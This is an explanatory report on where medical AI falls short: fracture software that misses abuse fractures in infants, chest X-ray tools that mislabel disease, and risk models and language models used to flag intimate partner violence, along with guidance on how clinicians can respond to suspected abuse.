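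BoneView interpreted 306 of the 367 images. It could not recognise frontal chest X-rays, or images of the skull, nasal bones, abdomen or whole body from the side, so the researchers left these out of the analysis. A fracture visible only on one of those images would not have counted as a miss, which matters most for the ribs.

There were 75 fractures, and BoneView found 46.1 per cent of them, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 56 per cent. The researchers counted "doubt" as a detection. BoneView found only 8 of the 28 classic metaphyseal fractures (28.6 per cent) and somewhat more than half of the others. Healing made little difference: sensitivity was 50 per cent for fresh fractures and 47.4 per cent for healing ones. (Those two figures imply a total of 48 per cent, so one of the published numbers is slightly off.)

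The researchers had expected a poor result because Gleamer's data contained few children under two. BoneView's stated training range of 0 to 109 years did not show this, because a single newborn is enough to make the range start at zero.

The sample was small, with only sixteen babies. They had nearly five fractures each, and fractures in the same child tend to be similar, so the uncertainty is probably greater than the interval suggests. None of the babies had accidental fractures, so the test cannot separate the effect of age from that of injury type. Most importantly, someone had already suspected abuse in every case. A baby who arrives with one swollen arm and a story about a fall may have only the arm X-rayed. Staff might then not order the survey that would show the other injuries if the software misses the fracture, or if it marks the fracture and they accept the story.

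### Retraining a related model

In the second part of the study, Evans and colleagues worked with Gleamer to find out whether suitable training data would help. They gathered 3,769 X-ray examinations of 1,740 children under five who had been investigated for suspected abuse. Of these examinations, 1,227 showed fractures. Each fracture had to be marked with a box before a model could learn from it, so a medical student drew the boxes and Offiah checked them. The pair had completed 329 examinations by the time of the test. The researchers added an equal number without fractures and used about four-fifths of the total for training and the rest for testing.

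| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, all fractures | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Sensitivity, all fractures | 44% | 52% |
| Specificity, all fractures | 61% | 67% |
| AUROC, rib fractures | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| Sensitivity, rib fractures | 8% | 23% |
| Specificity, rib fractures | 76% | 76% |

Evans and colleagues stress that both columns describe a single model inspired by BoneView, not the commercial product, which combines several models. The 44 per cent in the table is not directly comparable with BoneView's 46.1 per cent in the first test because the scoring differed. The first test counted each fracture separately, while the second gave the model credit for an examination only if it marked every fracture in it. A model that marked four fractures out of five would get no credit, even though its marks would have alerted a radiologist. The model may therefore have been better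 at telling injured children from uninjured ones than the table suggests.

The improvement is encouraging but uncertain. The confidence interval for the overall AUROC was 0.38 to 0.57 before retraining and 0.48 to 0.66 after, so the two intervals overlap and both include 0.5. The test set had 132 examinations, about half of them with fractures, so the gain in sensitivity amounts to roughly five more examinations read correctly. For rib fractures, the interval around the final 23 per cent is 0 to 49 per cent. The researchers also divided the data by examination, not by child. One child's first survey could have been in the training set and the follow-up survey in the test set, which would inflate the retrained model's results. Gleamer carried out the statistical analysis.

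Evidence from narrower tasks suggests that software can learn to recognise these injuries. Evans and colleagues cite a model by Tsai and Kleinman that detected classic metaphyseal fractures at only one site, the lower end of the shin bone. It had a sensitivity of 88 per cent and a specificity of 96 per cent, although the data included only 35 infants with the fracture. Another team's model for detecting rib fractures on children's frontal chest X-rays reached an AUROC of 0.84. Covering the whole skeleton is harder and requires many more labelled examples.

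### How abuse fractures drop out of the data

For *Detecting pediatric appendicular fractures using artificial intelligence*, Kavak, Kavak and colleagues (2024) built a fracture detector from 5,150 X-rays of children aged 2 to 18 at an emergency department in Ankara. They excluded bones with other disease and fractures highly specific to child abuse, such as chips at the corner of the metaphysis. In their discussion, they state that the abuse fractures were absent from their data and that they had not trained the software to detect them.

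The paper's main results look strong, with a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 92 per cent. However, one of its tables gives 95.8 and 72.3 per cent, and the text does not explain the difference. Whichever pair is right, it comes from data about children after the researchers had removed the typical signs of abuse.

*Artificial Intelligence in Paediatric and Adolescent Fracture Detection* (Calleja, Muscat and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 11 studies, several of which had similar exclusions. Kavak and colleagues and an earlier study from Zurich both left out abuse-specific fractures, and the Zurich team explained that the software was not trained to find them. Two other studies excluded children with a possible infection. One elbow study excluded dislocations, inherited disorders of bone growth and every fracture except the type it was looking for. Two studies of BoneView excluded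 the ribs, skull, spine and pelvis. When Calleja and colleagues pooled five studies, the software's sensitivity was 4 percentage points higher than that of human readers, but this is weak evidence of how the software performs on injuries and diseases that the studies excluded.

Each exclusion is defensible, since it is fair to test a product on the task its maker advertises, and abuse is difficult to establish from old records. But the exclusions reinforce one another. Developers have few labelled examples of abuse fractures, so they leave them out of training. Researchers then leave these fractures out of the test because the software was not trained on them. The published accuracy stays high, and hospitals comparing products have no figure for how well the software detects abuse fractures.

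Adding a few abuse cases to the usual test would not solve this. Suppose a tool finds 920 of 1,000 ordinary fractures, a sensitivity of 92 per cent. If researchers add five abuse fractures and the tool misses all of them, its sensitivity falls only to 91.5 per cent. Readers would notice these misses only if the researchers reported the abuse fractures separately.

### Results within scope

The same kind of software does well on common limb injuries. Ziegner and colleagues ran RBfracture on 1,672 X-ray examinations of children aged two and over in Leipzig. Its sensitivity was 92 per cent and its specificity 83 per cent. It missed 60 of 936 fractures, and more than half of these were slight buckles in the bone or small chips pulled off by ligaments.

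BoneView allows a closer comparison because researchers have tested it both inside and outside its scope. The adult figures below come from a study by Luiken and colleagues in Munich, which Morton reported for a radiology news site in *AI fracture detection tools tested head-to-head*.

| Patients and X-rays | Source | BoneView's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 2 to 17, forearm | Altmann-Schneider and colleagues | 93.5% |
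| Ages 2 to 17, lower leg | Altmann-Schneider and colleagues | 91.8% |
| Ages 2 to 17, elbow | Altmann-Schneider and colleagues | 90.7% |
| Adults, 22 body regions, old and new fractures | Morton | 75.6% |
| Babies, skeletal surveys | Evans and colleagues | 46.1% |
| Babies, classic metaphyseal fractures only | Evans and colleagues | 28.6% |

The studies used different versions of BoneView and counted fractures differently, so the exact differences between their results mean little. But the gap between the older children and the babies is too large for these variations in method to explain easily.

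The Munich study compared BoneView, Rayvolve and RBfracture on 1,037 adults. Rayvolve had the highest sensitivity (79.5 per cent) and RBfracture the lowest (60.9 per cent), while specificity was between 90 and 94 per cent for all three. They did worse on complicated injuries, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.73 for patients with multiple fractures. For dislocations, the AUROC was 0.62 for Rayvolve and 0.55 for BoneView, which is close to guessing. A tool can therefore miss a condition most of the time even when that condition is on its label set. *AI detection of knee joint effusion from radiographs* found the same problem with fluid in the knee, where sensitivity was 75 per cent for RBfracture but only 42 per cent for BoneView.

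Pape and colleagues tested Milvue's SmartUrgence on X-rays of 52 children with a Monteggia injury, in which one forearm bone, the ulna, breaks and the top of the other, the radius, slips out of the elbow joint. If doctors miss the dislocation, the elbow may grow unevenly and lose movement. The software found 81 per cent of the broken ulnas but only one of the 52 dislocations. The X-rays showed both the forearm and the elbow, but the software had classified them as forearm images. Pape and colleagues think this probably contributed to the failure, since the software looks for dislocations at the elbow. A doctor who sees a correct box around the ulna might well stop looking for other injuries. The researchers advise checking the position of the radius whenever the ulna alone appears broken.

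Software for CT scans shows a similar drop outside the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* (Husarek, Fuchss and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 44 studies. The pooled sensitivity was 0.77 for commercial products and 0.88 for non-commercial software, with nearly the same specificity (0.93 and 0.92).

The commercial products are not necessarily worse. All the tests of them used data from outside the developer's own collection, which generally lowers scores. Sensitivity was 0.94 on developers' own data and 0.85 on outside data. The products in the pooled comparison also looked for spinal fractures, for which software of every kind had the lowest sensitivity. A hospital should still expect results closer to those on outside data, because its patients were not in the developer's collection either.

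Accuracy varies by body part on ordinary X-rays too. In *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, Glinkowski, Kamiński and Obuchowicz (2026) found good and consistent results for hips and limbs, mixed results for ribs and the weakest results for the spine. Ribs are therefore difficult even for software that is meant to cover them.

### Other lung disease under a listed name

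Fracture tools mostly fail by leaving something unmarked, but chest X-ray tools can also give a real abnormality the wrong name. *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-ray* (Radiological Society of North America, 2023) describes a test of four commercial tools on 2,040 consecutive adult X-rays from Danish hospitals. The test covered fluid around the lung, a collapsed lung and airspace disease (a pattern that pneumonia can cause).

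One patient, a 71-year-old man with worsening breathlessness, had fibrosis, or scarring, in both lungs. Fibrosis was not among the three findings, and all four tools labelled it as airspace disease. A doctor who accepted that label might treat an infection the man did not have. In another patient, all four labelled a fold of skin as a collapsed lung. The tools' reports of airspace disease were correct only 40 to 50 per cent of the time.

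False alarms became more common as the number of abnormalities on the X-ray rose. This is a problem because patients often have several diseases at once. The test is three years old and the products have changed since, but it used consecutive patients, so the researchers had not removed the difficult cases.

### Risk models and extreme vital signs

Hospitals also use software that estimates a patient's risk of dying, based on vital signs and test results. These models are trained to predict death, and their input may include the decisive fact, such as a dangerously slow breathing rate. But the patient may be more severely ill than almost anyone in the training data.

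Pias, Afrose and colleagues trained several common types of model on intensive-care records, then tested them on invented patients (*Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*). They created these patients by taking the records of five real survivors with normal vital signs and changing one or more signs to dangerous values over 48 hours. They then checked whether the models' estimated risk of death rose far enough to trigger an alert. They report that, across all the invented cases, the models failed to recognise 66 per cent of the injuries.

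When only one vital sign was dangerous, two of the models recognised 38 per cent of the cases and a third recognised 22 per cent. When several were dangerous at once, the three models recognised 6, 46 and 69 per cent. The model that recognised 6 per cent used logistic regression, which adds up a weighted score for each measurement. Its estimate of risk can therefore only rise or only fall as a measurement increases, but both very slow and very fast breathing are dangerous. The other two models could in principle learn such a pattern, yet they too failed to react to very slow breathing. One of them also estimated a near-zero risk of death for 15 combinations of responses that indicate severe brain injury.

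Pias and colleagues trace the problem to the training data, in which most vital signs are close to normal and only about 13 per cent of patients died. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal it, because researchers usually test a model on a held-back portion of the same records. Giving deaths more weight in training did not reliably help.

The 66 per cent comes from a stress test of research models, not products in use, so it does not mean that hospital software misses two-thirds of critically ill patients. Patients with one extreme vital sign and otherwise perfect values may be very rare. Doctors reviewed only 18 of the 177,507 invented cases. The researchers labelled the rest from published normal ranges and treated every lasting extreme value as a death, although many such patients survive. The models also missed more than half of the 12 cases of gradual decline that doctors did confirm,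 detecting 44 per cent on average, but that sample is very small.

### Generalist models

A generalist model accepts images and text and answers in free text. Because it has no fixed set of labels, it can in principle name a bone tumour, rickets or an inflicted fracture even if no one listed these conditions in advance. In radiology this breadth is still limited. According to the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), which presents one developer's new model, most earlier generalist radiology models handle a single kind of image, overwhelmingly chest X-rays.

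*MMRareBench* (2026) tested 23 models on rare-disease cases with several images each. The best score for treatment planning was 49.2 out of 100, the weakest result of the four tasks. This score is not a rate of missed diseases, because another model did the grading and a treatment plan requires more than the right diagnosis. One reason given for the low score is that standard treatment plans for these diseases are largely missing from the models' training text. The same explanation applies to diagnosis, because even a model without a fixed set of labels is limited by its training data, which covers rare diseases thinly.

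Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave 32 real cases, mostly in orthopaedics, to seven systems that the public can use, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Nearly all the cases included an X-ray or scan. An orthopaedic surgeon graded the answers against what had happened to each patient, and a panel of 19 doctors reviewed the grades. The best systems passed 8 of the 32 cases, and the overall pass rate was 21 per cent.

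Many of the errors resembled those of narrow tools. The systems tended to stop reading an image after the first finding, and on one hip X-ray all seven missed the same faint second fracture. Every system failed the same eleven cases. In 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most systems picked the same wrong option, so asking a second system would often have confirmed the mistake. The wrong answers were fluent and gave no sign of doubt.

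These pass rates do not measure everyday performance, because doctors chose each case for a feature they expected to mislead a model. No doctors took the same test, so nobody knows how many cases a specialist would have passed. One of the researchers works for FutrBridge, a company that invites AI developers to test their models on the 28 cases it has not published. The results were also unstable. Six patients appeared twice, once in a multiple-choice question and once in an open one, and the verdict differed between the two formats in 16 of 42 comparisons.

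Generalist models therefore close part of the gap, because they can name conditions that a narrow tool cannot. They do not yet recognise those conditions reliably, and Sharma and colleagues cite studies in which consumer systems detected far fewer fractures than clinicians did. Neither *MMRareBench* nor *ClinEdge* reports results on inflicted fractures in babies, where the models' breadth would be most useful.

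A generalist model can also read the patient's history, which a fracture tool never receives. This could help it detect abuse and partner violence, because a mismatch between the injury and the explanation is often the first clue. But Sharma and colleagues found that the systems tended to follow a misleading history even when the image contradicted it. If a carer says a baby rolled off a sofa, a model with this tendency may interpret the X-ray to match that account.

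## Signs of domestic violence and what patient records reveal

In this invented case, 35-year-old Anna arrives at an emergency department at eleven at night with a painful left forearm. She says she slipped in the kitchen. Her partner does most of the talking, and he refuses when a nurse asks him to wait outside. Anna has come to the same hospital twice in the past two years, once with a broken nose and once with bruised ribs. Both times the doctor wrote "fall" in her notes. Tonight's X-ray shows a break in the shaft of the ulna, the forearm bone on the little-finger side. The broken ends are still in line, and the other forearm bone is intact.

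A fracture tool receives Anna's X-ray and a few details stored with it, such as her age and the body part imaged. It returns a copy of the image with the break boxed and correctly labelled "fracture". Most of the signs that someone hurt her are in information the tool doesn't receive.

| Where the cue is | What it is in Anna's case | Does the tool receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| The new image | Only the ulna is broken, and the ends have not shifted | Yes, but it has no label for the cause |
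| Earlier images | A healed break in the nose | No |
| The record | Two earlier injuries, both put down to falls | No |
| The room | A fall that explains the break poorly; a partner who answers for her and will not leave | No |

Together, these cues are a good reason to speak to Anna alone, though none of them proves abuse. People do fall more than once, and a worried partner may want to stay. A radiologist who sees only tonight's film, or a nurse who sees only the couple, will miss some of the cues.

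### Injuries that suggest an assault

People who raise an arm to protect their face may take the blow on the ulna. A German review, *Blunt force trauma in forensic radiology*, lists injuries to the ulna, hand and fingers as typical of self-defence. Typical injuries from the attack itself include a broken nose, a fracture of the left eye socket and, after a shove, broken ribs at the back.

Much of the imaging research comes from a group led by Bharti Khurana, an emergency radiologist in Boston. The group searched the records of six hospitals for women aged 18 to 50 who had broken only the ulna between 2005 and 2019. HealthDay (2020) reports that they found 62. Partner violence was the confirmed cause for 11 women and the suspected cause for nine, together about a third of the total. Half of the victims had reported a fall, according to ZME Science (2020), although Khurana said a fall rarely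 breaks the ulna. A broken ulna with its ends still in line and a reported fall are therefore more worrying together than either is alone.

The X-ray can carry some information about the cause, and software could print a reminder to ask whenever it found this kind of break. But it could not tell which women had been assaulted, since the other 42 had a different confirmed or probable cause. The sample is also small, and the researchers had to infer some causes from old records.

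Most emergency visits for partner violence do not involve a limb fracture. Loder and Momper (2020), in *Demographics and Fracture Patterns of Patients Presenting to US Emergency Departments*, estimated that partner violence led to 1.65 million emergency visits over nine years. The main diagnosis was bruises and grazes in 43.4 per cent of visits and a fracture in 9.7 per cent. Nearly half of the fractures were in the face. A tool that reads limb X-rays could therefore detect a fracture in at most about 5 per cent of these visits.

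### Patterns across earlier images

Khurana's research began with a young woman whose new nasal fracture appeared to be next to an old, healed one (BWH Bulletin, *Radiologists Detect Injury Patterns of Intimate Partner Violence*, 2017). Emergency radiologists look mainly for new injuries. Khurana warns that they may give old fractures too little weight, although a mix of old and new fractures can be crucial to recognising partner violence (Diagnostic Imaging, *Radiologists Can Help Spot Domestic Abuse, Sexual Assault*).

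The ulna study offers some support. Earlier images alone raised suspicion in 75 per cent of the confirmed cases, according to Diagnostic Imaging, but there were only 11 such cases, so that is eight or nine women at most. Staff had formally assessed or screened for partner violence in only 40 per cent of the confirmed or suspected cases.

In *Using radiology as a screening tool to identify intimate partner violence*, Lenehan, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on a larger scale by comparing 265 women who had reported physical violence by a partner with 875 women of similar age and race who had not. The women who had reported violence had 6,401 imaging studies, about 24 each, and the others had 13,462, about 15 each.

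| Measure | Ratio, abused women to controls | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of imaging | 1.5 | 1.5 to 1.6 |
| Odds that a study took place in the emergency department | 3.8 | 2.9 to 5.0 |
| Odds that a study took place overnight | 1.6 | 1.3 to 1.9 |
| Odds of cancelling a screening mammogram | 3.2 | 1.8 to 5.7 |
| Rate of injuries, all sites | 15.1 | 12.5 to 18.1 |
| Rate of facial injuries | 47.0 | 18.9 to 117.0 |
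| Rate of cranial injuries | 104.5 | 14.2 to 770.1 |
| Odds of several injuries in one visit | 4.7 | 1.5 to 14.1 |

The interval for cranial injuries is very wide, as happens when hardly anyone in the comparison group has the injury. The ratios for night and weekend imaging are too small to be much use in assessing one patient, since many people break bones at those times for other reasons. Repeated injuries are more informative, because abused women who had one injury were about five times as likely to return with a different one. However, all of these women had reported physical violence, so the ratios may be lower among those who tell nobody. A woman whose partner controls her money and movements without hitting her may have no injuries.

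In December 2025 Khurana's group presented an analysis of 151,544 radiology reports that also covered suicidal behaviour, meaning suicidal thoughts, self-harm or attempted suicide. Carey's *Radiologists can identify suicidal tendencies among abused patients* reports that suicidal behaviour appeared in the records of 84 of 503 women who had reported partner violence (16.7 per cent) and 31 of 1,238 who had not (2.5 per cent). Women with both partner violence and suicidal behaviour in their records had more than six times as many head, face and neck injuries and almost four times as many spinal fractures. The number of women is uncertain, because RSNA's *Intimate Partner Violence Injury Patterns Linked with Suicidal Behavior* (2025) gives 1,451 who had reported partner violence, nearly three times the 503 in Carey's account.

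When the researchers separated the two influences, partner violence multiplied the rate of head, face and neck injuries by 3.34 and that of arm injuries by only 1.33. Anna's old nasal fracture may therefore be a stronger warning sign of abuse than an arm injury generally is. According to RSNA, most of the women with suicidal behaviour showed it after reporting the violence, so a doctor who learns of abuse also has reason to ask about suicidal thoughts.

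### A model that reads the whole record

Software with access to the record could look for these patterns automatically. Gu, Villalobos Carballo, Khurana and colleagues (2026) built three such models in *Leveraging multimodal machine learning for accurate risk identification of intimate partner violence*. Their cases were 841 women who enrolled at a hospital's domestic abuse centre between 2017 and 2022, excluding 2020. The 5,212 controls were women of similar age and background with no diagnosis of abuse in their records. The researchers trained the models on 673 cases and 4,169 controls and tested them on the remaining 168 cases and 1,043 controls.

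The tabular model uses the structured part of the record, such as diagnoses, medicines, vital signs, emergency visits, and the site and time of each scan, as well as the level of deprivation in the patient's postcode area. For measurements that change, it receives summaries such as the highest, lowest, average and latest value. The text model uses doctors' notes and radiology reports, which a language model first converts into lists of numbers. The fusion model joins the two sets of numbers. All three pass their input to a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones.

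The researchers removed diagnoses that named abuse. They also cut the part of each radiology report that gives the reason for the scan, because a phrase such as "assault by head strike" would have revealed the answer.

| Women tested | Tabular AUROC | Text AUROC | Fusion AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test set | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Enrolled at the same centre in 2023 | above 0.82 | above 0.82 | 0.88 |
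| Enrolled at a second hospital's centre | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Abuse diagnosed, but never enrolled at the centre | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

(For the last group, a figure caption in the paper gives 0.81 for the tabular model and 0.78 for the text model.)

The results held up fairly well at the second hospital, though it belongs to the same network. The features the tabular model relied on included mental illness, chest pain, painkillers and frequent scans of the arm. Regular mammograms and cervical screening lowered its estimate of risk. Many of these features are also common among poor or chronically ill patients, which is one reason the model will flag women whose partners have never hurt them.

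The fusion model's 0.88 is its AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients, not the share it classifies correctly. Mass General Brigham's *Researchers Develop AI Tools For Early Detection of Intimate Partner Violence* and NIH's *AI tool predicts patients at risk of intimate partner violence* (2026) both wrongly describe it as 88 per cent accuracy. A program that never flagged anyone would be 86 per cent accurate on this test set, because it would be right about all 1,043 controls.

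Among women who enrolled in 2023, the fusion model flagged 80.6 per cent an average of 3.7 years before they sought help. The tabular model flagged 68 per cent, an average of 4.0 years before. If a doctor had asked those women about abuse at that point, some might have found help years sooner.

The models made a new prediction on each day that a woman had contact with the hospital, and the lead time runs from the earliest alarm. Each contact is another chance of an alarm, including for women who are not being abused. If the false-alarm rate were 27 per cent per visit, the chance of at least one false alarm over five independent visits would be 1 − 0.73⁵, or 79 per cent. Visits by the same woman are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but the 80.6 per cent means little without the number of controls that the model also flagged at least once. An early alarm also does not show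 that the abuse had already begun. The researchers knew only when each abused woman had sought help, so they labelled every day in her record as abuse.

Women who never tell anyone about abuse are the hardest to study. The women in the case group had sought help, and even the women in the last row of the table had abuse recorded in their notes. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that women reluctant to disclose abuse are underrepresented. Some of the controls may also have been abused without telling anyone, and if the model flagged them, the test counted those correct alarms as false.

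### How often an alarm would be right

The paper gives the sensitivity and specificity of the tabular and fusion models only as "above 73%". If both are taken as 73 per cent, with one prediction per woman, the positive predictive value depends only on the share of women who are being abused.

Two studies suggest a range for that share. *Electronic Health Record–Based Screening for Intimate Partner Violence* (Lenert, Rheingold and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which patients answered questions privately on the examination-room computer, and 1.5 per cent reported abuse in the past year. *Co-Occurrence of Multiple Risk Factors and Intimate Partner Violence* (Caetano, Cunradi and colleagues, 2020) describes a survey by research assistants of 1,037 patients in an urban emergency department, about 23 per cent of whom reported partner violence. Both figures depend on what patients were willing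 to report. In Gu's test set, 14 per cent of the women were cases.

| Per 1,000 women | Private screening (1.5%) | Gu's test set (14%) | Urban emergency department (23%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abused, flagged | 11 | 101 | 168 |
| Abused, missed | 4 | 38 | 62 |
| Not abused, flagged | 266 | 232 | 208 |
| Positive predictive value | 4% | 30% | 45% |

At the lowest prevalence, 24 of every 25 alarms would be false. In the emergency department, nearly half the alarms would be correct, but the model would miss 62 of the 230 abused women. About one in ten unflagged women would be experiencing abuse, so a low score does not justify skipping the question about it.

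A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms. An earlier model from Khurana's group, in *Intimate Partner Violence and Injury Prediction From Radiology Reports* (2020), had a sensitivity of 64 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent. At a prevalence of 1.5 per cent, it would give about 10 correct alarms and 49 false ones per 1,000 women, a positive predictive value of 16 per cent, but it would miss more than a third of the abused women.

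Undisclosed abuse among the controls would make these estimates too pessimistic. Suppose 5 per cent of the controls in Gu's test set, about 52 women, were being abused, and the model flagged them at the same rate as the known cases. Then 38 of its 282 apparent false alarms would have been correct, and the positive predictive value in the test set would have been 40 per cent, not 30. However, women who hide abuse may also avoid hospitals, which would give the model fewer records to use.

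### Language models and hidden abuse

Some software searches for abuse that a doctor has already written down, and some estimates a risk that nobody has recorded. *Artificial intelligence in intimate partner violence risk pathways*, a review from June 2026, warns that these purposes differ substantially. Searching the notes is useful because hospitals often fail to code abuse that appears in them. In Brazil, Dutra, Lorenzi and colleagues analysed the meaning of free-text notes and concluded that this could help staff identify violence earlier (*Evaluating FrameNet-Based Semantic Modeling for Gender-Based Violence Detection in Clinical Records*, 2026).

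Retrieval would not help Anna, whose notes say "fall". A prompt in *Social Determinants of Health Prediction for ICD-9 Code with Reasoning Models* (2026) shows why. It instructs a language model to code physical abuse when a note mentions assault or domestic violence, but to assign no code for accidents, falls or "recent argument with partner". These rules are sensible because a billing code should not rest on a guess, but they also mean that when the notes give a false explanation for an injury caused by abuse, the record will contain no abuse code.

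Language models do well when the abuse is explicit. For *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, Vowels, Vohra and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 short case descriptions based on survivors' reports of partner violence, plus 130 about suicide, self-harm or substance misuse. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, both now old models, identified the right problem every time. For partner violence, their severity ratings matched the survivors' own in 88 and 86 per cent of cases. But the abuse in these descriptions was explicit. In one, for example, a woman's partner isolates her, monitors her movements, shoves her and takes her earnings. The researchers caution that real disclosures are fragmented and that none of the descriptions was deliberately ambiguous.

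Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, tested how AI assistants respond when the signs are spread across a conversation. With three mental health support workers, they wrote nine scenarios about depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, each with five cues. The user revealed the cues either in one message or gradually, while asking for help with everyday tasks. Four models (Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V4, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5) responded as the support workers thought they should in 26 to 59 per cent of conversations when the cues came together, but in only 3 to 6 per cent when they were spread out. The rates for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 fell less, from 68–97 per cent to 59–87 per cent.

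These figures combine all three problems, and the models were helping a user with chores, not reviewing a medical record for signs of abuse. A model explicitly told to look for it might do better. The result is still relevant because the cues in a patient's record are also scattered, often over years and among notes about other things.

The sex of the victim and the perpetrator can also affect whether a model identifies abuse. For *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection*, Prama, Fudolig and colleagues (2026) took 475 posts from an online relationship forum and rewrote each one with every combination of male and female victim and perpetrator. When the victim was a man, all four models were less likely to label the same story as abuse if the perpetrator was a woman. The GPT model labelled 17.1 per cent of these stories as abuse when the perpetrator was a man, but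 only 12.2 per cent when the perpetrator was a woman. When the victim was a woman, Gemini 3 and Llama 4 identified abuse more often if the perpetrator was also a woman, while the other two models did so less often. Nobody had established which posts described abuse, so the study shows that the models were inconsistent but not which answers were wrong. Male victims are at a further disadvantage with Gu's models, which were trained only on data from women.

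AI responses to signs of abuse can also vary by language. In *Same violence, different answer*, Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) asked seven models, in nine languages, to write a woman's apology to a partner who wanted to track her location. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never wrote it. The other five refused more than three times as often in English as in Chinese. Writing a letter is a different task from reading a patient record, but a hospital whose patients speak many languages has reason to test its software in each of them.

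### The case for using such tools, and the objections

The main argument for record-based tools is that the present system misses most victims. Clinicians are busy, the relevant visits may be years apart, and a patient like Anna may see a different doctor each time. *A Novel Technique to Identify Intimate Partner Violence in a Hospital Setting* describes partner violence as profoundly underdiagnosed, partly because emergency departments use screening questions inconsistently. Software can review every earlier visit before the doctor enters the room, even if the patient is unwilling to speak and the doctor suspects nothing.

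One objection is that false alarms will lead doctors to suspect innocent partners. Gu and colleagues accept that a wrong label can cause distress and damage trust between patient and clinician, but they argue that clinicians should use the score to start a conversation, never as a diagnosis. A false alarm then does much less harm, since a woman loses little by hearing a tactful question she did not need. This works only if staff treat the alarm as a reason to ask, because with a positive predictive value of 4 per cent, a doctor who assumed the alarm was right would be wrong about nearly every patient flagged.

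The danger is greater if the partner sees the alarm. A controlling partner may know the patient's passwords and read her record online, or look over the doctor's shoulder at the screen. A hospital can reduce this risk by keeping the score off the pages patients see and avoiding pop-up warnings. Lenert's trial used an alert that did not interrupt the clinician's work, so a discreet design is feasible. But a hospital may not be able to hide the score where patients have a legal right to their full record, and a patient cannot ask it to delete a score she does not know about.

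The objection about control is that a woman may have decided not to tell her doctor about abuse because she fears losing her children, her home or her life, yet the software infers it. According to NIH, Khurana's answer is that "the goal is never to force disclosure". A supportive question leaves the choice with her, but the risk score is stored whether or not she answers, and other staff may act on it. Hospitals could partly address this by telling patients that they use the software, letting them opt out and deleting scores after the visit.

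Asking patients about abuse is a simpler alternative to predicting it from their records. The US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on preventive care, already recommends screening women of reproductive age for partner violence. In Lenert's trial, private questions on a computer raised the share of patients screened from 45 to 65 per cent, and the share who reported abuse in the past year from 0.1 to 1.5 per cent. When patients disclose abuse themselves, the doctor does not have to work out whether a model's alarm is false.

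A risk model could still help with patients whom screening misses, such as those who answer "no" at first, or with deciding whom to ask again, but nobody has yet shown that it does. *AI-Enabled First-Response Support After Sexual and Gender-Based Violence*, a review from July 2026, describes a model that combines records and notes, but presents it as decision support rather than a tested service. On present evidence, a hospital that does not ask patients about violence in private would gain more from starting to do so than from buying a risk score.

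### What to do when abuse seems likely

Anna's doctor needs to see her alone before asking about violence. Saying "yes" in front of her partner may put her in danger later, and a "no" would be unreliable. Staff can separate them without accusing anyone, for example by taking her alone to the X-ray room. Mass General Brigham notes that patients are more likely to disclose abuse when a clinician they trust asks in private. If Anna needs an interpreter, it should not be her partner. Chang and colleagues cite Australian service providers who found that abusers who interpret can control what health staff and the police hear.

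*Experiences of Domestic Violence in Adult Patients with Brain Injury* advises clinicians to have information and sources of help ready before they ask a patient about domestic violence. They should also know their state's reporting law and explain it to the patient before asking, because some laws require clinicians to report certain injuries even if the patient objects. The patient can then decide how much to say, knowing what the clinician may have to report.

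The doctor can ask Anna plainly, "Breaks like this sometimes happen when someone hits or grabs an arm. Did anyone hurt you?" If she says yes, health workers should assure her that she is not to blame and let her wishes determine her care, according to Chang and colleagues' summary of the World Health Organization's handbook. The doctor should ask whether it is safe for her to go home and offer to put her in touch with a specialist service. British practitioners can use the DASH checklist to judge the danger. Peart and colleagues explain that 14 or more "yes" answers would normally lead to a meeting of several agencies, and that practitioners can also refer a case on their own judgement. Anna decides whether to call the police or leave her partner, unless the law requires a report or a child is at risk.

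If she says no, the doctor treats the fracture and tells her that help is available and that she can come back. A leaflet may be unsafe to take home, so she may prefer to memorise a telephone number. Pressing her for an admission would repeat the loss of control she may already face at home.

The notes should give Anna's account in her own words, describe each injury and where it is, and separate what the doctor saw from what the doctor suspects. "Patient says she slipped; isolated fracture of the ulnar shaft; partner declined to leave" is more useful to the next clinician than "fall", and safer than an unsupported statement that her partner hit her. Staff should store the notes where he cannot read them. Peart and colleagues cite a Home Office analysis of domestic homicides. In six of the reviews it covered, practitioners said they might have judged the risk differently if they had considered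 the earlier assessments together.

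## Experiments on whether clinicians catch the machine's errors

Clinicians can fail to correct diagnostic software in two ways. They may accept a wrong output despite contrary evidence, for example by treating a man for pneumonia because a chest X-ray tool labelled his scarred lungs "airspace disease". They may also stop looking when the software marks nothing, and so miss a bone tumour on a film where a fracture tool found no break. Both are forms of automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine's output.

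The second failure matters most for conditions outside a tool's label set, because the tool will often leave them unmarked. However, much of the evidence on this failure comes from volunteers with no medical training, while the studies of wrong outputs mostly tested doctors.

### Targets the software leaves unmarked

In *When and Why Might a Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?*, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) tracked the eye movements of 47 untrained people as they searched for a letter T among Ls on a noisy grey background, which stood in for a medical image. For some of them, software marked 75 per cent of the Ts and a few of the Ls.

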